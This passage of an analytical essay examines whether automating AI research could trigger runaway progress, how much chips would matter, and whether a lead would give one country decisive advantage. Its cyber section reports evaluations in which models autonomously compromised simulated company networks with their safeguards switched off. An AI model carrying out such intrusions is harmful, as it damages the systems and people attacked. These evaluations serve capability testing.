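Tadepalli uses the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance. This seems the most relevant measure because it determines how many automated researchers a developer can run. One study of open models found that this compute fell about 3.2-fold a year on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. Tadepalli pools this with three other estimates to get about 2.5-fold, and compares that with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold. The resulting r is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. But this calculation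 counts only people as inputs, so it is exposed to the same upward bias from leaving out compute.

Taken together, these numbers favour an r slightly above 1 if one ignores growing compute and slightly below it if one does not.

### Tasks that resist automation

A laboratory could approach full automation for years without reaching it, so it matters whether progress could take off beforehand.

In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the work, and that share shrinks as AI improves. Takeoff then requires that the compute needed to run models fall fast enough, measured by the r of 1.07 above, and that models take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. For the second condition, Tadepalli calculates a separate return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though its interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Neither kind of progress can replace the other, because models that need less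 compute still have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, and models that can do more tasks without needing less compute have to divide the same chips among more tasks.

Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The result depended most on the speed of efficiency progress. Takeoff occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

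The figure of 3.45 is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. It comes from METR's time horizons and Tadepalli's numbers, on which each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The calculation assumes that a model can do every research task below a certain length and none above it. But deciding to abandon a line of research may take a scientist only an hour, and models remain poor at such decisions. Ord (2026) also points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests.

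*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond software. In its model, progress in one area of research helps the others, and a richer economy pays for more research. With software research fully automated and only 5% of research automated elsewhere, a simple simulation reaches infinite growth within six years. Tasks that resist automation do not prevent this if automation of the rest advances fast enough, but Chan and colleagues say that data are lacking on which tasks would resist and how much they would slow progress. This wider feedback loop also depends on hardware and investment, which take longer to respond than software.

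### Limits on working in parallel

In the standard equation, adding researchers speeds up progress without limit. If λ is 0.8, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress about 250 times faster, so a year's work takes a day and a half. This is hard to believe. Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many Alec Radfords could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

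Trammell (2026) adds, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, that a project can absorb only so much labour at once. Some computations have to wait for earlier ones, and adding chips allows more experiments to run at once but doesn't shorten any of them. The researchers also need to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their findings. Better tools can raise the limit, and Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents.

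An r above 1 is then no longer enough to predict a runaway. If the tools for working in parallel improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the runaway happens as before. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the underlying technology, it still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. An r below 1 rules out a runaway on fixed inputs in every case.

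Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share code and experiment logs without onboarding. But they are also much more alike, which may slow progress. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, and objects mainly to how confidently people predict when it will happen. An experiment could measure when extra agents stop helping by setting larger and larger groups of them to work on one problem, such as making a small model train faster, for a fixed time.

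### Long training runs

A training run of three months limits how often AI can build its successor. In the 17-month example, the last six doublings of A happen within seven months, which is enough time for only two such runs. A developer could partly get around this limit by improving the same model repeatedly through post-training, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either would help.

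Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. Ord shows that if this time cannot fall below some minimum, A cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements are, because only a finite number of generations fit into that time and each adds a finite amount.

Even with a fixed generation time, growth can be faster than exponential if each generation improves on the last by a larger factor than the one before. For instance, if every generation added the square of its current level, A would grow doubly exponentially. However, Ord finds it plausible that each generation would improve on the last by about the same factor. In that case, progress accelerates while AI is shortening the loop, settles at a much faster but steady percentage rate once the loop cannot get any shorter, and eventually levels off.

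Early data would not show which of these paths AI was on. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would not reach infinity at any finite date, even though the first few months would look like the start of a runaway. The apparent doubling of Anthropic's pace since late 2025 is as consistent with a single step up as with the start of a larger acceleration. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop was getting shorter.

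### Data

On current trends, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress, according to Chan and colleagues. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this limit by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones a computer can verify. Much of AI research allows the same approach, because an agent can change code, run it and see whether training gets faster.

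Biology is harder because feedback comes from slow, expensive experiments. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would make current kinds of model good at tasks whose results no algorithm can score. An explosion might therefore produce systems that far surpass people at programming and AI research but improve much more slowly at other things. It is also uncertain how much data matters overall. Ho and Whitfill think a software-driven explosion would be less likely if most past progress turned out to come from better data, although AI systems can also filter data and build practice environments for their successors.

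### How far and how likely

Any runaway must eventually end, because r will fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains remain after full automation. It equates this to 6 to 16 years of recent progress, since the effective compute used in training has been rising about tenfold a year. The nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' example use up fewer than three orders of magnitude, so on this assumption they would not reach the ceiling. But the range is a guess, and Ord lists lower ceilings, including those set by training data and by the neural network design itself.

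*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and eight other economists, examines when AI would produce "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or training compute. Two of the nine summarise the results in METR (2026). The most uncertain link is how much the rate of algorithmic progress rises as models become more capable. They consider whether shortages of data, compute or experiments might end an acceleration, and don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. They "cannot rule out" a long and rapid acceleration, but describe their numerical estimates as very loose. Chan and colleagues cite the same work for their view that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold for such an acceleration but are probably approaching it.

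Forecasters have been more sceptical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked forecasting experts whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They gave this an 18% chance in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on projects lasting a month. That seems too low for full automation, since a tenfold jump in pace would produce about that much progress even with r at 0.8. But people might still have to choose the projects for a system that excels at month-long work, and then the jump could be much smaller.

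## Why would chips matter once AI does the research?

Full automation would end the shortage of researchers but not the need for chips. Automated researchers would need chips to run, to test their ideas and to train the next model. A country with fewer chips would therefore almost certainly progress more slowly on its own. How much more slowly depends on how far extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments, which nobody knows. The answer affects both how well export controls would work and whether AI progress could run away in the first place.

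### Where the compute goes

Final training runs take a small share of a developer's research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public product. Epoch later estimated similar proportions for Chinese companies.

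Running AI researchers is a newer use of chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think spending on such agents was probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. Under full automation, spending on agents would replace spending on staff, and the automated researchers would compete with their own experiments for chips.

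### The size of an automated workforce

Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of automated researchers on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is one working day for a person. Dividing one by the other gives the workforce:

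10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

The calculation uses all the compute OpenAI has for running models, including what now serves its customers. If an expert-level system needed ten times as much compute per token as today's models, the estimate would fall from 20 million automated researchers to 2 million. The estimate also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. A company that replaced 2,000 human researchers with 20 million automated ones would have ten thousand times as many researchers with ideas to test, but no more chips for testing them.

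### A rival with a seventh of the compute

On the same assumptions, a rival with a seventh of OpenAI's compute could run about 2.9 million automated researchers. It could progress at more than a seventh of OpenAI's pace, because λ, the response of progress to extra labour, may be below 1. The rival would advance at 21% of OpenAI's pace if λ is 0.8, and at 38% if λ is 0.5. If Trammell is right that a project can absorb only so much labour at once, and that limit is below 2.9 million researchers, OpenAI's extra 17 million would add nothing.

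The rival could also devote a larger share of its chips to research. If the leader used two thirds of its compute to serve customers and the rival used all of its compute for research, the sevenfold gap in total compute would shrink to a 2.3-fold gap in research compute.

Having to train models as well as run experiments makes the rival's position harder. Suppose the leader has 100 units of research compute and, like OpenAI in 2024, uses 10 for the final training run and 90 for experiments. The rival has about 14. If it matches the leader's final run, it has only about 4 units left, and the leader can do 21 times as much experimental work. If it instead divides its compute in the same proportions as the leader, its final run is a seventh the size of the leader's. Assuming both sides use the same methods, the relationship between compute and capability that Cunningham and colleagues use implies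 that the rival's model would then score about 13 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For comparison, 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model.

A slower pace also leaves a rival further behind when progress accelerates. With λ at 1 and r at 1.39, a leader reaches ten times today's pace in 23 months. A rival with a seventh of every research input would go through the same stages at a seventh of the speed, taking more than 13 years. The least realistic assumption in this example is that the rival copies nothing from the leader.

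### Can researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), between research labour and compute, which is how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. Below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce limits research progress.

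The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices, allowing for fixed differences between the companies. Their first version treats research compute as the input that labour works with. Their second divides research compute by the compute used for training, which gives the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its best models.

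| | Research compute | Frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Range across other checks | 0.89 to 2.77 | −0.77 to 0.13 |
| Interpretation of main estimate | Labour can readily replace compute | Labour cannot replace experiments |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two results conflict because frontier models grew so quickly. The price of a unit of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies responded by using far more compute per employee, which looks like substituting compute for labour. But each frontier-scale experiment needed so much more compute that its price rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. They would presumably have replaced those experiments with cheaper labour if they could.

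Neither estimate is reliable. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest figure is for research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute was 1:3 in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the estimate based on that number could be badly wrong. Epoch's 90% and 10% imply a ratio of 9:1 for the same company in the same year, which is 27 times higher. An error that was the same for every company and year would not change σ, but there is little reason to trust that the ratio stayed constant when the sources disagree this much about a single year.

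The more optimistic estimate is fragile too. It falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although it is on the other side of the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with other economists, calls their findings inconclusive.

The value of σ determines what a runaway on a fixed stock of chips would require:

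- **σ above 1:** The condition is the familiar one, r above 1.
- **σ equal to 1:** Extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight in research. If compute has two thirds of the weight, r must be above 3, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.
- **σ below 1:** Research effort has a ceiling. With σ at 0.5 and the same weights, even infinitely many researchers would raise it by only half. A runaway would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, in which case human researchers could have started one by themselves.

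Takeoff occurred in 49% of draws from Tadepalli's model, but the model leaves out shortages of both training and experimental compute, so it cannot settle whether chips would still matter once AI does the research.

Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, as Chan and colleagues note. If a run a thousandth of the size were as informative as a full one, a developer could run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full run. However, this would be a one-time gain. If experiments are the bottleneck, the predictions would have to keep getting better to sustain runaway progress.

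Some improvements also show their full value only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25, so a small test would miss most of its value. Such designs also inflate estimates of r, but Davidson thinks the effect is small because companies probably compare models only a few months or a year apart. In another of Davidson's invented examples, correcting for this lowers a year's efficiency gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold. That would reduce r by about a sixth, enough to move Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 below 1.

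### A tension in the case for chip controls

If experiments need ever more compute as models grow, limits on chips hurt a rival badly, because no number of automated researchers can make up for the missing compute. But the leader's progress would also depend on how fast it could add chips, so an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be unlikely. The leader would still be ahead, but a small lead would be less alarming without such an explosion.

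If small experiments are enough to advance AI research, an intelligence explosion is more likely, but a rival needs fewer chips to take part. Each software improvement would also let the rival run more AI researchers on the chips it already had. Advocates of export controls who expect both an imminent explosion and a rival unable to take part without American chips therefore have to explain how both can be true.

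Chips can still matter if labour replaces compute easily, as long as the size of the workforce matters. A rival with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers, even though it has enough compute for any single experiment. This is the situation in the 13-year example. It requires that the leader's extra millions of researchers do useful work, so λ cannot be too low, and that the leader's discoveries do not spread. Secrecy seems the harder condition to meet, since an employee can reveal a software discovery in a conversation.

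A compute bottleneck might also arrive late. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a feedback loop can strengthen or weaken as AI improves, producing a "growth spurt" that later fades. Software efficiency might double several times before researchers ran short of informative experiments. The leader could gain a lot of ground during such a spurt, and its rival would then have to catch up when chips mattered more than before.

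The leader could also keep buying more chips with the revenue from more capable AI. Progress could then accelerate even if labour were a poor substitute for compute, and a country without access to chips would miss out on much of the gains. But this slower loop would probably take years to open a large gap, which gives a rival time to build its own chip factories and data centers.

### Does a compute lead become an algorithmic lead?

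Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, argues that chips would still matter. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which in turn make the compute more productive. This cycle speeds up as models take over more of the research. On this view, better algorithms can't replace chips, because developers need chips both to find the algorithms and to use them.

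Developers' spending supports part of this argument, since a company would not devote most of its research compute to experiments unless it thought they were worth the expense. But the argument also depends on the leader keeping its findings to itself and on the returns to extra experiments remaining high.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The May essay had attributed most historical gains to simply using more compute. Both can be true, since the essay covers more than a decade, but the recent pattern is more relevant to a decision about chips today.

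IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports similar remarks by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who added that progress could speed up further without much larger training runs as AI takes on more research into algorithms. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the strongest, such as Mythos, may have used more compute.

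Anthropic needs many chips even if its individual training runs are small. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours on chips like Nvidia's H100 running at 40% of their top speed. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $200 million, or 2% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but it also pays for agents and experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

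Algorithms could therefore account for most recent progress and still take a large stock of chips to discover. Kaplan's account does, however, change the position of a follower that learns the methods. If a frontier model needs only 10^26 operations, far more countries can train one than can do the research that made it possible.

Many useful methods become public. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. These gains appeared in runs of 10^19 operations, ten million times smaller than runs of 10^26, so even developers with few chips could obtain them. The experiment cannot measure how much more the leading companies gained from methods they kept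 secret.

The falling cost of running models also helps followers. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 Epoch AI analysis in which the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute could, after three to eleven months, run as many copies of a model at a given level of performance as the leader runs today. The real delay would be longer if the developer could not get better chips, because part of the fall in price came from hardware.

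The leader's costs fall too, so by the time the follower can run 20 million of today's automated researchers, the leader can run 140 million of them, or a smaller number of better ones. Cheaper AI helps a follower reach a fixed milestone, such as its first automated researcher, but doesn't close the gap at the frontier. Limits on chips seem more likely to delay that milestone than to prevent it. The delay might be months if the methods spread, or years if the leader can keep them secret.

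## Would a lead give one country a decisive advantage?

The first country to fully automate AI research could probably gain a large advantage in cyber operations within months and make slower gains in weapons and economic output. A decisive advantage, large enough to prevail over every rival whatever they did, is much less likely. The leader would have to neutralise almost all of a rival's nuclear warheads before the rival caught up or the leader lost control of its own AI systems.

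### From a research lead to domination

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages that would allow its holder to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, including safety from existing and future attacks. A state that could destroy its rival's cities but would lose its own in return would not meet that standard.

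A lead in AI research would take a country that far only if the country could:

1. keep the lead while rivals tried to copy, steal or rediscover its methods
2. turn better models into usable systems, such as hacking tools or weapons
3. deploy those systems on a large enough scale to matter
4. defeat or deter whatever the rivals did in response.

Even a lead of several years in a powerful technology can end without giving the leading country control over a rival. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it had few bombs at first and never tried to disarm the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

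Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls, doesn't claim that a lead would give one country a decisive advantage. Its *2028* essay warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Anthropic expects a continuing contest over who builds the best models, who adopts AI most effectively at home, whose AI the rest of the world uses, and who stays politically stable through the transition. But it thinks the US and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that a lead in AI would extend across the technologies that matter for national security.

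The claim that a lead gives a country an advantage it must win again every year is easier to defend than the claim that it gives permanent supremacy. But it also weakens the argument that controls are worthwhile even if the danger is improbable. Such an advantage is very valuable, but a government would have to weigh it against the drawbacks of controls, as it would with any other policy.

### Two countries six months apart

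Chan and colleagues give an illustrative growth series in which software efficiency doubles nine times in 17 months. The calculation below applies that series to two countries, which they do not do, to show how a modest lead could grow. It assumes that both countries follow exactly the same path and that the follower starts six months later.

| Months since the leader's full automation | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Capability gap, in months of progress at today's speed |
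|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 15 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 16 |
| 17 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 26 |

By month 17 the leader has just passed ten times today's pace. It is 5.7 doublings ahead, and a doubling takes 4.5 months at today's pace, so the capability gap equals about 26 months of progress at that pace. The leader could run roughly 50 times as many automated researchers per chip as the follower, compared with 2.6 times as many when the follower started. However, the follower is still six months behind, so it will have the leader's month-17 capabilities by month 23.

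Over two recent years, METR's 50% time horizon rose from about four minutes to 12 hours. Additional compute contributed to that rise, so the software gap in the example would probably be somewhat smaller.

The result depends mostly on r, the returns to research effort. If r is exactly 1, the gap remains six months' worth. With the less favourable values used earlier, λ = 0.8 and β = 1, the gap shrinks to about two months' worth by the time the leader completes its ninth doubling, more than six years in. The initial lag matters too. In the fast case, a three-month lag leads to a gap of 17 months' worth, and a one-year lag leads to a gap of 35 months' worth.

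The assumption that both countries follow identical paths is unrealistic, and the real gap could be larger or smaller than it implies. A follower with fewer chips would fall further behind in time as well as in capability, while one that learned the leader's methods would catch up. The follower would also catch up if the leader reached a limit on further progress. If that limit came at nine doublings, the gap would close within six months.

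The leader therefore has about six months to achieve something the follower cannot undo. This is more feasible in some fields than in others, because a 26-month software lead helps much more in hacking than in shipbuilding.

### Cyber operations

Governments and theorists have long described cyber weapons as strategic, but attackers have rarely achieved broad, lasting effects with them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons: attackers struggle to predict an operation's effects, to work within complex secrecy rules and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, many experts expected a sweeping cyber offensive, but cyberattacks played only a modest part. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) attributes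 this partly to the months of planning and thousands of hours of labour that a sophisticated attack requires.

Millions of automated experts would end that labour shortage. Sulmeyer thinks this is the main way AI will make cyber operations more strategic, and expects less change in the other two constraints.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how quickly the labour constraint is easing. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The institute then spent five months building a much harder test called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved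 it in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacking a thousand such networks would take about $168,000 of computing, a trivial sum for a government, and the attacks could all run at once.

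The test was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, but a state with its own models would operate without them too. Breaking into a company network is also different from disabling a country. To get a decisive result, an attacker would have to enter thousands of dissimilar systems, predict what would happen when they failed, and keep them from recovering.

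Results on real software and hardware are less lopsided. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of the firm's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. This was still a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved only 17% of the hard challenges.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. A country's model could meet this high threshold long before the country could paralyse a rival.

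The US has already had brief exclusive access to such a capability. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built it first, Beijing could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure. The publicly known effects were mostly defensive, but secret operations might have left no public trace, so this is weak evidence about how much a government could gain from such a lead. It does show that a country can reach a new level of capability first without gaining a visible, lasting advantage over its rivals.

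### Weapons research

Anthropic expects that a state could field new AI abilities in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms in "weeks, not years". This is plausible for software on equipment that a military already owns. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and an update could make such a swarm more effective without new hardware.

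New hardware takes longer. Suppose a weapon needs a year of design, a year of testing and two years of production. If AI did the design instantly and nothing else changed, the total would fall from four years to three. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technological development much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time.

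A lead in design can survive slow production. If both countries need two years to build a weapon, the one that finishes the design six months earlier also gets the weapon six months earlier. But those two years give the rival time to notice, prepare countermeasures or speed up its own work. A country with better factories may also finish the weapon first despite designing it later. China manufactures more than any other country, so the US could lose a six-month design lead during production.

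Advocates of the faster view can reply that AI would improve the factories too. Automated engineers could run better simulations, choose more informative experiments and design robots to carry them out. This would eventually shorten every stage, but building the robots and laboratories would take time, so during a six-month lead a country would rely mostly on the equipment it already had.

Biological weapons are a partial exception, because viruses copy themselves. As Chan and colleagues point out, a vaccine has to be manufactured, distributed and given to each person, so AI could speed up the threat much more than the response. But a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it, so it raises the risk of catastrophe more than the chance that one country prevails.

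Armed forces would also have to reorganise. In a RAND report on future warfare, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine how AI could affect four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They think the US military might have to change important parts of how it operates to benefit. They recommend looking for ways to use AI that draw on large numbers, deception, resilience to cyberattack and more freedom for junior commanders to decide how to carry out orders. Better models would not make these changes by themselves, so a military built around a few expensive ships and aircraft could have the world's best AI and still be badly placed to use it.

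### Nuclear deterrents

Destroying most of a rival's nuclear weapons would not be enough. Suppose the rival could launch 500 warheads and the leader had a 99% chance of stopping each one, by whatever means. On average, five would reach their targets. The chance of stopping all 500 would be 0.99^500, or less than 1%. To have a 90% chance of stopping all of them, the leader's chance of missing each warhead could be no more than about 1 in 4,700.

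This treats each warhead as a separate problem, but real warheads can be lost or survive in groups. A flaw in the rival's command system might disable many at once, and a single undetected submarine could preserve dozens.

AI might help the leading country find a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, interfere with the systems that transmit launch orders, or intercept missiles in flight. Tracking submarines across an ocean requires sensors in the water, and missile defence requires large numbers of interceptors. Only interference with command systems could plausibly be ready within a few months of an AI breakthrough. The leading country could not test it on the rival's actual systems beforehand, and a failed attempt could bring retaliation against its own cities.

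The rival could also adapt, for example by giving submarine commanders more authority to launch by themselves or by planning to launch as soon as it received a warning. Both would make accidental war more likely and a disarming attack less attractive. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom warns that military technologies that would give a decisive advantage to whoever struck first could trigger arms races. A rival that merely suspected such a technology might consider sabotage or an early attack, even if the leader actually had little chance of disarming it.

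Surviving nuclear forces are, for now, the best reason to doubt that a lead in AI research would become decisive. Nobody can rule out that a far more capable AI would find a reliable way to neutralize them. But it would also have to build whatever the method required and convince a government to trust it, all within a short lead, and the claim that this would happen needs much more support than it has.

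Nuclear weapons deter invasion much better than they deter a gradual loss of influence, because no government wants to start a nuclear war over a lost market or a hacked ministry. A country that stayed ahead in AI for years might therefore come to dominate its rival without ever giving it a good moment to use them.

### Economic output

The economic advantage from a lead depends on how long the lead lasts and how fast AI makes economies grow. If two equal economies each began to grow by 30% a year after automating, one of them six months before the other, the earlier one would be about 14% larger. If output instead doubled every year, which no large economy has come close to, the gap would be 41%. A tenfold difference from a six-month lag would require output to grow 100-fold a year.

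A longer lead has more effect. If one country stayed two years ahead while both economies doubled every year, its economy would be four times as large as the other's. If growth kept accelerating, the difference would widen further, as the capability gap does in the six-month example. The leader might also use its extra income to buy up scarce chips, energy and machinery. But it would have to realize these gains through power stations, factories and ordinary companies, and turning them into military power would take years.

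The country with the best models might not be the one whose economy grows fastest. Anthropic acknowledges that China could make up for having slightly weaker systems by adopting them faster and selling cheap, subsidised AI abroad. China already prioritises putting AI into its industries and robots. If most of the economic value comes from using good models widely, a research lead of a few months would matter less than the ability to reorganise a hospital or a factory.

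### Slow adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply this point to society as a whole. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. An earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but not suddenly.

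Defenders of the decisive-advantage argument can reasonably reply that some uses of AI need very little adoption. An intelligence agency can give a new model to a few hundred specialists and begin operations the same week, without persuading hospitals, regulators or the public. AI research needs even less adoption. Governments have also overridden normal procedures in wartime.

Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to the idea of a rapid economic takeover, a fairly strong one to a rapid transformation of the armed forces, and a weak one to rapid gains in cyber operations. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked results and how well it does on open-ended ones. Breaking into a network has a clear test of success, unlike deciding what to attack, predicting how the enemy would respond and judging when to stop. The leading country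 could therefore become extremely good at hacking without a comparable improvement in strategy.

### How far behind rivals would be

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to an Epoch AI analysis that Chan and colleagues cite. On cyber tasks, AISI found that open models lagged by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and by less in evaluations covering progress up to February 2026. RAND's Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that by April 2026 AI agents had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

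If this continued, a leader would have only a few months before much of the world matched its current capabilities. It would be hard to dominate rivals in that time.

Yet a short lag is less reassuring if progress accelerates. In the example above, a four-month lag would produce a capability gap at month 17 equal to about 21 months of today's progress. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the more recent capability jumps of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The comparison covers only models that outsiders can test. A company could use its best automated researcher internally for months before releasing anything, in which case the public lag would understate its lead.

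Companies could also stop releasing their best models. Anthropic observes that Chinese developers seem to be doing this, and a government that believed a lead was decisive would have strong reason to order its own companies to do the same. It would also have to prevent the theft of model weights. The four-month lag therefore reflects how quickly capabilities spread while companies compete for customers, and may not predict how quickly they would spread from a secret national project.

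### Gains for defenders

Software maintainers can use the same models as attackers to find flaws. According to Anthropic, the developers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn.

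For months, attacks did not rise to match this surge of repairs. But by late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. They used freely available hacking software with cheap open models against organisations that had neglected basic security.

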